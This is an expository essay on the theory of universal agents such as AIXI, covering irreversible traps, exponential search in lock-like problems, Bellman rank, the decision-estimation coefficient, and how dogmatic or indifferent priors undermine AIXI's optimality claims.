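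In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object to all measures that compare an agent with the best policy from wherever the agent has ended up, including asymptotic optimality. They point out that an agent that enters hell is "considered successful" by such a measure, because all its later actions are optimal. Their example is a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards.

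Counting wrong decisions can even rank an agent that collects less reward above one that collects more. In the two-armed bandit, an agent that always pulls the left arm collects 600 units of reward in 1,000 steps but fails Hutter's test, because all 1,000 decisions are wrong. An agent in hell passes the test with no reward at all, since it makes only one wrong decision.

Hutter's defence is convincing for HeavenHell, where the agent could not have improved its chances by being more careful. But counting wrong decisions does not distinguish bad luck from recklessness. Suppose a harmless first step showed the agent a truthful sign naming the action that leads to heaven. An agent that ignored the sign and went to hell would still have made only one wrong decision.

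Exploration can also give an agent linear regret even if it makes at most one wrong decision. In Kosoy's example of a trap, action *a* gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while action *b* leads to a state with no reward and no exit. The agent can take *b* at any time, so it has to avoid *b* on every step. Suppose it normally takes *a* but picks one of the two actions at random on 1 percent of its steps. It falls into the trap after 200 steps on average, and its chance of lasting 1,000 steps is below 1 percent. Once trapped, it misses a reward of 1 on every step.

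Kosoy observes that when the performance measure takes earlier disasters as given, algorithms with guarantees for broad classes of environments typically eventually enter every trap they encounter. An agent that must become optimal in every environment has to try everything, because an untried action might be the best one.

### Traps and the theory of general agents

The sign in the modified HeavenHell helps only an agent that has reason to trust it, because the class of all computable environments also contains the one in which the sign is false. Kosoy concludes that traps are impossible to overcome without prior knowledge of the environment, which raises the question of where that knowledge comes from and how to express it mathematically.

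This question is central to a research programme that Kosoy set out in 2018 and revised in 2023. The programme aims to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, starting from AIXI. Kosoy lists traps among the main problems with AIXI as a model of ideal intelligence, because they rule out any interesting regret bound over the environments AIXI is meant to handle.

Kosoy argues against giving up such bounds and settling for Bayes-optimality, which AIXI has by definition. An agent that is good only on average over a huge range of possible worlds might do well in the actual world by coincidence. In her view, a theory of intelligence should explain why intelligent agents outcompete agents that rely on instinct, and why an intelligence that evolved in a narrow environment works in so many others. Evolution may have tried many priors and kept one that suits our world. That would make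 the success less of a coincidence, but it wouldn't explain why a simple prior suited to our world exists.

Kosoy also shows that whether something counts as a trap depends on how one describes the agent's uncertainty. Suppose there is only one environment, in which a fair coin decides, after the agent's choice, which action leads to heaven. An agent that knows the environment's rules still has an expected reward of *m*/2, so an uninformed agent that also gets *m*/2 has no regret. The agent's prospects are the same as in the original example with two equally likely environments, where its regret was *m*/2. The regret differs because it includes only the reward lost by not knowing the environment's rules, not the reward lost to chance within them. A theory of which classes are learnable must therefore first specify which uncertainty counts as ignorance of the rules and which counts as chance.

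The 2023 version separates two difficulties. First, traps make finding the Bayes-optimal policy intractable, even for a few small, deterministic Markov decision processes. Second, it is unclear what learnability and learning speed should mean when some mistakes are irreversible. The second difficulty remains for AIXI even though it has unlimited computing power.

Two ordinary features of the world make traps hard to assume away. Other agents have memories, so an agent generally cannot undo the impression it has made on them. An agent can also be destroyed or have its program altered, which Kosoy models as a move into a state with no exit. The agent cannot learn about this danger by experiencing it, because afterward it can no longer use what it learned.

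People nevertheless avoid many traps. Children explore a great deal while their parents keep them from fatal mistakes. Kosoy's own regret bound uses a similar arrangement, in which the agent sometimes lets an advisor who never enters traps choose its action. That leaves the question of how the advisor learned what was safe. Earlier generations and evolution are part of the answer, but they too had to learn in a world with traps.

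Kosoy's tentative explanation is that our environment is favourable. A single person or small group has usually found it hard to lead all of humanity into a trap, so human history somewhat resembles learning in episodes, with each life as one episode. An obvious objection is that people can avoid some disasters, such as nuclear war, by reasoning about them instead of learning by trial.

Kosoy responds by looking for environments that an agent can explore in layers, safely learning enough in each layer to recognize the traps in the next. She has not yet found a satisfactory way to formalize this condition. It seems to depend on the whole prior rather than on each environment separately, and she acknowledges that it may amount to just assuming that the prior is learnable.

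## Searching for a rare reward: exponential dependence on complexity

Even without traps, an acting agent does not get a bound like Solomonoff's. If only one of many actions earns a reward and nothing indicates which, any agent has to search for it. The search can take about 2<sup>*K*</sup> steps, where *K* is the complexity of the environment.

### The OnlyOne example

In Hutter's OnlyOne example, an agent has *N* actions. One of them gives a reward of 1 every time, all the others give 0, and the agent observes nothing except the reward. A lock with a six-digit code is a problem of this kind with a million actions. The class contains *N* environments, one for each action that could be correct.

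If every action a deterministic policy tries fails, the policy receives the same reward at every step, so its sequence of actions is fixed in advance. In the first *N* − 1 steps it tries at most *N* − 1 different actions, which leaves at least one untried. In the environment where that action is correct, the policy makes *N* − 1 errors.

Randomizing only halves this number. If each action is equally likely to be correct, an agent can do no better than try them one by one without repeating any. It is then equally likely to make 0, 1, …, *N* − 1 errors, so it makes (*N* − 1)/2 on average. A randomized policy is a random choice among deterministic ones, so its average over the *N* environments is no lower, and in at least one of them its expected number of errors is at least (*N* − 1)/2. Trying the actions in random order achieves exactly this average in every environment.

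Hutter considers only correct actions with a complexity of about log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. Most actions qualify, because few have a much shorter description. For these actions, *N* is about 2<sup>*K*(μ)</sup>, and no error bound that depends on *K*(μ) alone can be much lower than 2<sup>*K*(μ)</sup>. The restriction excludes simple codes, which an agent could find sooner by trying them first, as a thief might start with 123456.

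For an environment with a complexity of 20 bits, the worst case is about a million errors for a deterministic policy and about 524,000 for a randomized one. Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 28 errors on a deterministic sequence of the same complexity, by Hutter's loss bound. The agent needs 20 bits of information to identify the correct action, but its first failure provides only about 1.4 millionths of a bit because it rules out just one of about a million possibilities.

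OnlyOne has no traps, so the agent can take the correct action at any time, and once it has found that action it need never lose reward again. An agent that tries each of the *N* actions in turn until it finds the correct one has a total regret of at most *N* − 1. Its average loss per step therefore goes to zero, which makes it asymptotically optimal. But the search may take longer than the agent's lifetime. If actions are 64 bits long, an agent that tries a new one at each of 2<sup>32</sup> steps has about a one in four billion chance of finding the reward.

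### Rewards at the end of a sequence

The same problem arises with only a few actions per step when the reward depends on a whole sequence of them. For example, a game with a secret winning sequence of moves can be represented as a tree in which the agent chooses among *A* actions at each of *H* steps and then starts again from the root. Only one of the tree's *A*<sup>*H*</sup> paths ends in a reward. Each path corresponds to a single action in OnlyOne, so the agent needs on the order of *A*<sup>*H*</sup> episodes to find the reward. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million paths.

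Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved a lower bound for a version with noisy rewards. Every path pays 1 with probability 1/2, except one that pays 1 with probability 1/2 + ε. Until an algorithm has run about

$$\frac{A^H}{72\,\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, there is some environment in the family where it has at least a one in three chance of failing to name the best path. For two actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.5 million episodes.

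The proof compares each environment with a reference environment in which every path gives a reward with probability 1/2. Like Solomonoff's bound, it uses the chain rule to write the total difference between the two environments' data as a sum over episodes. An episode contributes to the sum only if the agent takes the special path, because rewards on every other path have the same distribution in both environments. Telling a 60 percent chance of reward from a 50 percent chance takes on the order of 1/ε² visits to the special path. The agent doesn't know which path is special, so it has to visit them all about that often.

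Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, restate the result using the tree, which has exponentially many states. The number of states doesn't explain the number of episodes, however, because the original construction has only 2*H* states, a good one and a bad one at each level. The correct action in a good state leads to the next good state. Any other action leads to a bad state, and the agent then stays in bad states until the episode ends. The agent sees which level it has reached, but not whether its state is good or bad. With 20 binary choices, there are only 40 hidden states but about a million possible action sequences, of which one is correct.

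The exponent depends on how long the observations stay uninformative. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) describes a combination-lock problem with only two hidden states, where the observations reveal nothing for the first *m* − 1 steps. Learning it takes on the order of *A*<sup>*m*−1</sup> samples. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) compares the actions in such a problem to the lock's dials and extends the argument from the number of samples to regret.

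Starting partway through can help with an ordinary lock. If every dial but the last is already set correctly, only *A* positions are left to try. But *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) constructs a problem that cannot be learned efficiently even with restarts from a given distribution of states. The problem divides *H* steps into √*H* blocks that share one hidden key of √*H* binary actions, and the number of samples needed is exponential in the length of the key.

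AIXI has a single life without restarts. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2005) studies this situation for environments with finitely many hidden states, assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent approximates a restart by acting at random until its earlier position hardly matters. It then tests how well it can do over a short stretch, randomizes again, and gradually moves on to longer stretches. The share of time it spends on restarts shrinks to zero.

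Even-Dar and colleagues proved an upper bound on the time this agent needs to bring its average reward close to the optimum. The bound does not depend directly on the number of hidden states, but it is exponential in the number of steps that the optimal policy needs to approach its long-run average. This is because the agent has to tell different histories apart, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With two actions and two observations, there are about a million histories of ten steps. They believed that this exponential dependence could not be improved in general, but they did not prove it.

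### Informative feedback and shared structure

The exponential dependence disappears if the agent can see whether it is still in a good state, because it can then solve the lock one step at a time. After a wrong action it sees the bad state at once, and in the next episode it repeats the actions that worked and tries a different one where it failed. With two actions per step, it fails at most once at each of the 20 steps, so at most 20 episodes fail instead of about a million.

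The agent still has to explore systematically. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a lock with *H* + 2 visible states to show that an agent that explores by taking occasional random actions can need about 2<sup>*H*</sup> episodes, because it is so unlikely to choose the whole sequence correctly by chance. A better algorithm can avoid this exponential dependence, which no algorithm can do for the hidden lock.

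Structure shared between actions has a similar effect, because trying one action gives information about others. Suppose actions are 20-bit codes and the reward is the fraction of bits that are correct. The agent can try one code and then change its bits one at a time to see which changes raise the reward. Each problem in the table has about a million possible solutions.

| Problem | What the agent learns from a failure | Failures in the worst case |
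|---|---|---|
| OnlyOne | this action is wrong | about 1 million |
| OnlyOne with a hint | the correct number is higher, or lower | 20 |
| 20-bit code with partial rewards | how many bits are correct | 20 |
| Hidden lock, 20 binary steps | this sequence is wrong | about 1 million |
| Visible lock, 20 binary steps | which step was wrong | 20 |

### When the history already describes the environment

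An agent can also learn from observations unrelated to its failures, which is how Hutter proposes to make a weak bound useful. Suppose an OnlyOne environment displays the 20-bit code early on, but written backwards. Given that history, a very short program can describe the environment by reversing the displayed code. If the program is 3 bits long, the limit falls from about a million errors to 8. Hutter applies the idea to supervised learning, in which a teacher provides examples.

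In his set-up, the environment shows the agent pairs, such as an object and its name. Sometimes it leaves the name out, and the agent earns a reward for supplying it. Let *R* be the relation between objects and correct answers. A short program that reproduces many examples has to contain a description of *R* in some form, so the programs with the most weight in AIXI's mixture come to contain one even if the agent never earns a reward. The agent needs rewards only to learn to answer questions by using *R*. That rule is short however complex *R* is, so a little reward information is enough.

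Without examples, the rewards would have to supply all the information about *R*. Suppose there are 1,000 objects, each with one of 1,024 names assigned at random, so *R* contains about 10,000 bits. A teacher can show the agent every object's name in 1,000 examples. An agent that learns from rewards alone faces a separate OnlyOne problem for each object and averages about 512 wrong guesses per object, or more than 500,000 in total.

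Hutter's argument is informal, and weights of the form 2<sup>−*K*</sup> lack the property that would turn it into a bound. The argument also works only if the environment supplies the information. Ordinary OnlyOne environments never do, and the class of all computable environments contains many of them.

### Bellman rank and bilinear classes

Learning theorists have looked for conditions that exclude hidden locks but include more realistic problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that two natural conditions are not enough separately. The first compares the agent only with policies that use just the current observation. The second gives the agent a list of candidate value functions, which predict the future reward for each action, and guarantees that the correct one is on the list. The hidden lock can satisfy either condition and still require about *A*<sup>*H*</sup> episodes.

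Learning is efficient if transitions are deterministic and the list contains the correct function, which must depend only on the current observation and action. The number of episodes needed is then polynomial in *A*, *H* and the number of hidden states per level, and does not depend on the number of possible observations. The hidden lock does not meet these conditions because the value of an action depends on whether the earlier actions were correct, which the current observation does not show.

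Jiang and colleagues replaced these conditions with a more general one, a low Bellman rank. A correct value function's prediction at each step equals, on average, the next reward plus its prediction one step later. The Bellman error of a value function is the average difference between these two quantities. It depends on where it is measured, and therefore on the policy that brought the agent there.

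The Bellman errors at one step can be arranged in a table, with a row for each candidate function and a column for each policy that could bring the agent to that step. If the table has rank *d*, every column is a weighted sum of the same *d* columns. The Bellman rank is an upper limit on *d* over all steps. In a Markov decision process, it is at most the number of states, because the error under any policy is a weighted average of the errors in individual states. For the visible lock, which has two states per level, it is at most 2. In the hidden lock, a candidate function that wrongly predicts a better reward for one path is inconsistent only along that path. Few columns can therefore be calculated from the others, and the rank is about *A*<sup>*H*−1</sup>.

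Their algorithm follows the candidate function that promises the most reward. If the promise holds, it stops. Otherwise it finds a step where the predictions are inconsistent and eliminates every candidate that fails the same test. Ignoring sampling error, each new test at a given step is independent of the earlier ones there, so the algorithm needs at most *d* tests per step. Without constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of episodes is at most

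$$\frac{d^2H^3A\,\ln|\mathcal F|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where |𝓕| is the number of candidates. For a visible lock with 100 binary steps and 2<sup>100</sup> candidates, this is about 6 × 10<sup>8</sup>/ε². The lower bound for the hidden lock of the same length is about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup>/ε². At 20 steps, the first formula actually gives the larger number, so the advantage appears only in longer problems.

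*Bilinear Classes* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach to nearly all the models then known to allow efficient learning. It requires only that the Bellman error be no larger than a product of two vectors, and that the agent can estimate this product for every candidate from the same data. If the optimal value of each action is a linear function of known numerical features of the state and action, learning can still take exponentially many samples. The paper shows that a polynomial number is enough under the slightly stronger assumption that the optimal value of each state is also linear in known features.

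Some efficiently learnable problems fall outside these classes, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) adds that algorithms for such general settings typically need infeasible amounts of computation, though this doesn't matter for an agent with unlimited computing power.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

The decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives lower bounds as well as upper bounds. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) explains that a large coefficient indicates many models that differ greatly in loss but are hard to tell apart. One version of it is

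$$\min_p\,\max_M\,\big[\,\mathrm{loss}_M(p)-\gamma\cdot\mathrm{info}_M(p)\,\big].$$

The agent chooses *p*, the probability of taking each action. An imagined opponent then chooses the true model *M*. The loss is the reward the agent can expect to miss, and the information measures how well the resulting observation would distinguish *M* from the agent's current estimate. γ sets how much lost reward a unit of information is worth.

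In OnlyOne, suppose the agent's current estimate is that no action pays. If action *i* is in fact the correct one and the agent takes it with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the expected loss is 1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*. The agent sees something unexpected only if it takes action *i*, so the information is *p<sub>i</sub>*, on a scale where certain detection counts as 1. The opponent picks the least likely action, so the agent's best choice is to make all actions equally likely. The result is

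$$1-\frac{1+\gamma}{N}.$$

With a million actions and γ = 1,000, this is 0.999, almost the largest possible loss. By contrast, the coefficient is already zero at γ = 1 when the agent predicts a bit that it currently believes to be 0. If it guesses 0 and is right, it loses nothing. If it is wrong, it loses 1 but learns the truth with certainty, so the expression is 1 − γ.

Upper bounds based on the coefficient also include a term for estimating the model, which grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate models. For 2<sup>20</sup> models this logarithm is about 14, the same as *K* ln 2 in Solomonoff's bound for a 20-bit source. OnlyOne is much harder than prediction because of the exploration term. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) points out that the lower bounds include only the exploration term, and describes the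 gap between upper and lower bounds as largely unsolved.

Newer versions change how the coefficient counts information. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) introduces a "fuzzy" coefficient, which replaces a sharp cutoff between models that resemble the estimate and models that do not. A model at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, but only half its regret is included. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) replaces information with coverage, roughly how well data from the agent's chosen actions would reveal the rewards of the alternatives. This version applies to contextual bandits, in which the agent sees relevant information before each choice but its actions do not affect what comes next.

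The formula above is incomplete when actions do have later effects. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) notes that the value of future steps must then be bounded separately. Treating each complete path through a lock as a single action avoids this, but gives *A*<sup>*H*</sup> actions. Since the class of all computable environments contains hidden locks of every length, no fixed γ keeps the coefficient well below 1 for the whole class.

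## How the choice of prior undermines optimality

Every agent fails in HeavenHell and OnlyOne, so they do not show a weakness specific to AIXI. But AIXI's prior can also make it fail in a two-armed bandit, where no mistake is permanent and simple algorithms soon find the better arm.

### From an average to a single environment

AIXI is Bayes-optimal for the universal mixture, so no policy has a higher value on average over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. This does imply a bound for the true environment μ, though a very weak one. Call the difference between the optimal value and a policy's value the policy's gap, and suppose that some policy has an average gap of *g*. AIXI's average gap is then at most *g* as well. If μ has weight *w*, it contributes *w* times AIXI's gap in μ to this average, and no other environment contributes a negative amount. Therefore

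$$V^{*}_{\mu}-V^{\text{AIXI}}_{\mu}\;\le\;\frac{g}{w}.$$

For an environment with a complexity of 20 bits, the weight *w* is about one millionth. Even if *g* were only 0.01, the bound would be about 10,000, far above the largest possible gap of 1. Solomonoff's proof uses the same weight but takes its logarithm, so the factor of a million becomes a limit of 20 bits on the total error. The bound on values keeps the full factor because values are averages of rewards, and no logarithm is taken.

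### Why AIXI stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only while it expects exploration to increase its reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give an example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step *i* and 1 from then on. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 always giving 0, and spreads the other half over the possible values of *i*, with 1/4 on *i* = 0 and less on later steps. The discount factor is 0.9.

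Trying action 1 at step 0 has a one in four chance of finding a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise loses one step of reward. Its value is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from never trying it. But if the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward is then only 1/103. Another test would be worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent returns to action 0 and never tests again.

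The same calculation for other steps shows that a single failed test at step 9 or later ends all testing. If action 1 starts to give reward after the agent's last test, the agent loses half a unit of reward per step forever. As in the two-armed bandit, it never gets the evidence to correct its estimate.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, at least in the weaker sense that the gap between its performance and the optimum, averaged over time, goes to zero. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. His result covers every Bayesian agent with a static prior, meaning one fixed at the start and updated only by Bayes' rule.

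An agent that stops exploring cannot be asymptotically optimal. Suppose AIXI tries some action for the last time at step 1,000, and its rewards stay well below the maximum. Some other computable environment behaves identically unless the agent tries that action again after step 1,000, in which case it gives a reward of 1 forever. AIXI never tries the action again, so its history and actions are the same in both environments, and it remains far from optimal in the second.

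Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk when an untried action could destroy it. This argument does not apply to a bandit problem, where testing an action can lose the agent at most one step's reward.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly a prior can distort AIXI's behaviour. They start with any computable policy π, however poor, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first action that departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture combines the two:

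$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

This mixture is still universal, because it contains ξ and so gives every computable environment positive weight. Leike and Hutter call the corresponding prior dogmatic.

ν and ξ assign the same probability to every percept as long as the agent follows π, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights at 1 to ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99 percent sure that departing from π leads to hell, however long it follows π.

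Departing from π is then worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099 for ε = 0.01, even if the agent would receive the maximum reward forever whenever the threat is false. AIXI therefore follows π as long as π's expected value under ξ is above 0.01. AIXI's value estimates for the policy it follows converge to the truth, so in the long run π's actual rewards determine whether AIXI keeps following it, and it departs only if they are close to zero.

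A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any bandit arm that gives some reward, or in any loop with some reward in a Markov decision process. Leike and Hutter also apply the construction to sequence prediction, with a policy that guesses only every third bit correctly. AIXI then gets a third of the possible reward, less than the half it could expect from tossing a coin. This partly answers Hutter's question of whether AIXI predicts as well as Solomonoff's scheme, since with a long horizon it predicts worse under some universal priors.

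In prediction tasks, the threat does not deter an agent that looks only one step ahead. Once the agent can tell that π's next guess is wrong, following π would earn it almost nothing on that step, so it has no reason to do so.

Leike and Hutter built another bad prior, the indifference prior, for agents with a finite lifetime of *m* steps. They use a universal computer that treats the first *m* bits of every program as a mask and flips the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1. All masks are equally likely, so the masked actions look like coin tosses whatever the agent does. The expected percepts therefore don't depend on the agent's actions, and every policy is equally good. This prior is much more contrived, since it needs a computer on which no program is shorter than *m* bits, and a fixed computer no longer has this effect if the agent's lifetime increases.

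### Changing the universal machine

These priors correspond to different choices of the universal computer, or universal machine, that defines program length. For prediction, the choice makes little difference, because it changes *K* by at most a constant. *Realism about the external world* (2026) states the corresponding result for Solomonoff's mixtures. If *M<sub>U</sub>* and *M<sub>V</sub>* are the mixtures for two machines, there are positive constants *c* and *C* such that, for every sequence *x*,

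$$c\,M_U(x)\;\le\;M_V(x)\;\le\;C\,M_U(x).$$

Theorists call such results invariance theorems. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that the mixtures for different machines converge as data accumulate, but denies that this solves the problem of finding a universal prior.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected value, and that action can differ between two priors even if their weights differ by at most a constant factor. More data may not correct the choice, because the priors may disagree only about actions that the agent never takes.

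Doubling a prior probability can change whether an agent explores. In the two-armed bandit, the agent that starts at 20 percent tries the right arm, but the one that starts at 10 percent never does. The table compares how such changes affect AIXI and a predictor of deterministic sequences. For the predictor, it uses Hutter's loss bound, which allows about 1.4 more errors for each extra bit of complexity.

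| Change to the prior | Size in bits | Extra errors allowed to a predictor | Effect on AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the weight of the lucky case in the bandit | 1 | 1.4 | can lose 0.4 per step forever |
| Add a dogmatic threat with ε = 0.01 | about 7 | about 10 | obeys π while it expects more than 0.01 |
| Use the indifference prior for *m* steps | *m* | more than *m*, so no guarantee | all actions tie |

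The indifference prior is bad for the predictor as well as for AIXI, since it makes the predictor's bound useless for *m* steps. The dogmatic prior is the more serious problem for AIXI because a change of only seven bits, which hardly affects a predictor, can stop an agent from ever taking an exploratory action.

### Pareto optimality

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal for any universal prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter regarded this as a necessary condition for an optimal agent. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments.

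Suppose some policy σ did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history *h*. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that reproduces the percepts in *h*, then makes every later reward 1 if the next action is π's and 0 otherwise. In this environment π does better than σ, which contradicts the assumption.

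The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action. Such environments exist for every policy, including one that repeats the same action forever, so no policy is dominated by another. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that ignores all its observations. Restricting the class to environments with finitely many hidden states doesn't change this, since the construction needs only a few states.

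### Legg–Hutter intelligence

A stricter criterion weighs gains in some environments against losses in others. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its average value over all computable environments, again weighted by simplicity:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

The scores lie between 0 and 1. When the test and the agent use the same universal machine, AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Leike and Hutter examined what happens when the machines differ.

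The first argument keeps the test fixed and changes the agent. Some computable policy scores very close to the minimum, because a finite table can store the worst possible actions for all the steps that matter under the discounting. A dogmatic prior for that policy makes AIXI behave in almost the same way, so it scores almost as badly.

An agent's score also depends on the prior used to weight the test environments. For any given AIXI, there is an environment where its first action leads to reward 0 forever and every other first action leads to reward 1 forever. If the prior gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Similarly, for every computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a universal machine whose prior gives that policy nearly the highest score.

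A Legg–Hutter score is thus meaningful only relative to a machine. The examples use deliberately bad machines, so they do not show that AIXI is unintelligent under an ordinary one. But the definition allows such machines, so a theorem about all universal priors has to cover them too.

### Consequences for a proof

No sublinear regret bound for AIXI in bandits can depend only on *K*(μ) and the number of steps and hold for every universal machine. For example, suppose a bandit's left arm gives a reward of 0.6 and its right arm gives 1, and AIXI has a dogmatic prior for always pulling the left arm. For small enough ε, AIXI never pulls the right arm, and its regret after *m* steps is 0.4*m*. The new prior raises the bandit's complexity by only a fixed number of bits, so the bound would still grow sublinearly in *m* and the regret would eventually exceed it.

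Unlike the regret in HeavenHell, this linear regret is a failure of AIXI, because an agent that tries both arms once loses almost nothing. Leike concludes that AIXI's remaining optimality results are all either trivial or subjective, and calls AIXI a relative theory of intelligence, meaning that it depends on the prior.

A proof therefore needs a stronger assumption about the prior than universality. For the bandit, it would be enough to assume that the lucky case has a prior probability above 13 percent. A general bound would need a similar condition for every action that might be worth trying, and putting positive weight on the true environment does not guarantee that condition.

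The alternative is to change the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the finding that a bad universal prior can keep AIXI from converging to optimal behaviour, and notes that adding exploration, for example through Thompson sampling, reduces the problem. Agents that explore in this way sometimes take actions other than the one they estimate to be best, so they are no longer Bayes-optimal.

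### Optimality by construction

Hutter also offered a defence that needs no theorem about the true environment. In a bandit whose arms pay 1 with unknown probabilities, the traditional Bayesian approach is to treat every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely and maximize the expected total reward. John Gittins showed that, with geometric discounting, the exact solution is to calculate an index for each arm from that arm's record alone and always pull the arm with the highest index. This is widely considered optimal. AIXI does the same with weights of 2<sup>−*K*</sup> in place of the uniform prior, so it can be called optimal by construction. Theorems that compare AIXI with an informed agent would then measure only how much harder it is to act without knowing μ.

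The comparison is fair, because the Gittins solution can also have linear regret. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.6, and the agent has a uniform prior over the other arm's chance of giving 1 rather than 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should try the unknown arm first. If that pull fails, its estimate falls to one third, and it should return to the safe arm for good. If the unknown arm in fact succeeds 90 percent of the time, the agent has a 10 percent chance of abandoning it after the first pull and losing an average of 0.3 per step from then on. The expected regret over *m* steps is at least about 0.03*m*.

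The Gittins agent fails only through bad luck, whereas an agent with a dogmatic prior fails every time. The Gittins agent's uniform prior over one number is also easier to inspect and criticize than AIXI's prior, which covers every computable environment and has weights that depend on an unspecified universal Turing machine.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Hutter, Legg and Orseau, state in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every environment, but that no agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. They also say that AIXI naturally stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain.

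This shows that anyone who accepts the prior and cares about expected reward has no reason to prefer another policy. It does not show why anyone should accept the prior. Nor does it show how much reward AIXI will collect in its actual environment, which a performance bound was supposed to do. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest training an approximate universal agent on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

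Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* why objective guarantees remain difficult. An agent meant for a very wide range of environments cannot rely on the usual simplifying assumptions, such as the Markov property. Its probabilities may not even add up to one, because some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. One then has to decide how to interpret the missing probability.

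The best action can depend on how one interprets a prior whose probabilities add up to less than one. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 with a probability of 50 percent and the other 50 percent is missing. Rewards count half as much with each step. If the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies before the reward arrives, always choosing action 1 has a value of 1 and always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3. If one instead rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, always choosing action 2 has a value of 2 and becomes the better choice. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death.

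### The search for a natural machine

The problem would be smaller if some universal machines were clearly more natural than others. In 2009, Hutter called identifying them the most important of his open problems, and probably the hardest. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined moving at random between machines. A move was more likely when one machine could simulate the other with a short program. If the process settled into stable long-run frequencies, these could serve as weights for the machines, but Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists.

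Leike and Hutter point out that accepting only machines that can simulate a chosen reference machine, and be simulated by it, with short programs just moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. This restriction also doesn't reliably exclude dogmatic priors. A machine with a dogmatic prior needs only about seven bits to simulate the reference machine when ε = 0.01. The number of bits needed in the other direction depends mainly on the complexity of the policy, which is low for a policy such as always pulling the left arm.

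In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) instead propose giving the universal machine access to all the information the learner already has, such as a snapshot of the web. They call this its information vantage point. A program can then be short if the information it uses is available there. The choice of machine matters less, because if the learner knows of a more suitable machine, the snapshot contains a simulator for it, which a short program can look up.

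A theorem shows that a competing predictor can beat a universal predictor only to the extent that the competitor's code contains information about the data that the universal predictor's prior lacks. The theorem holds for any data sequence, even one that an adversary chose. But it concerns prediction, and it does not limit the reward an agent can lose by leaving an action untried.

Background information could help an agent by making the true environment easier to describe. If it shortened the description of μ from 20 bits to 3, the weight *w* would rise from about a millionth to an eighth, and the bound *g*/*w* would fall to 8*g*. This bound would be informative if some policy had an average gap *g* well below one eighth. Whether such a policy exists depends on how much weight the resulting prior gives to pairs of environments like those in HeavenHell, where every policy does badly in at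 least one.

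## Is game playing nearly as hard as general intelligence?

Hutter gives only an informal description of how AIXI would play games such as chess. He explains that game playing has "(nearly) the same complexity as fully general AI", and that quantitative results for AIXI are "difficult (but not impossible) to obtain". He doesn't prove the comparison, and only observes that nearly every AI problem could take the form of a game.

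Hutter's remark concerns an agent that starts without the rules of the game, and the difficulty lies in how many games it must play to learn them. AIXI's unlimited computing power does not remove this difficulty. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) lists chess, go and backgammon among the problems that infinite computation makes trivial, since a computer could then search the whole game tree, but that search requires the rules.

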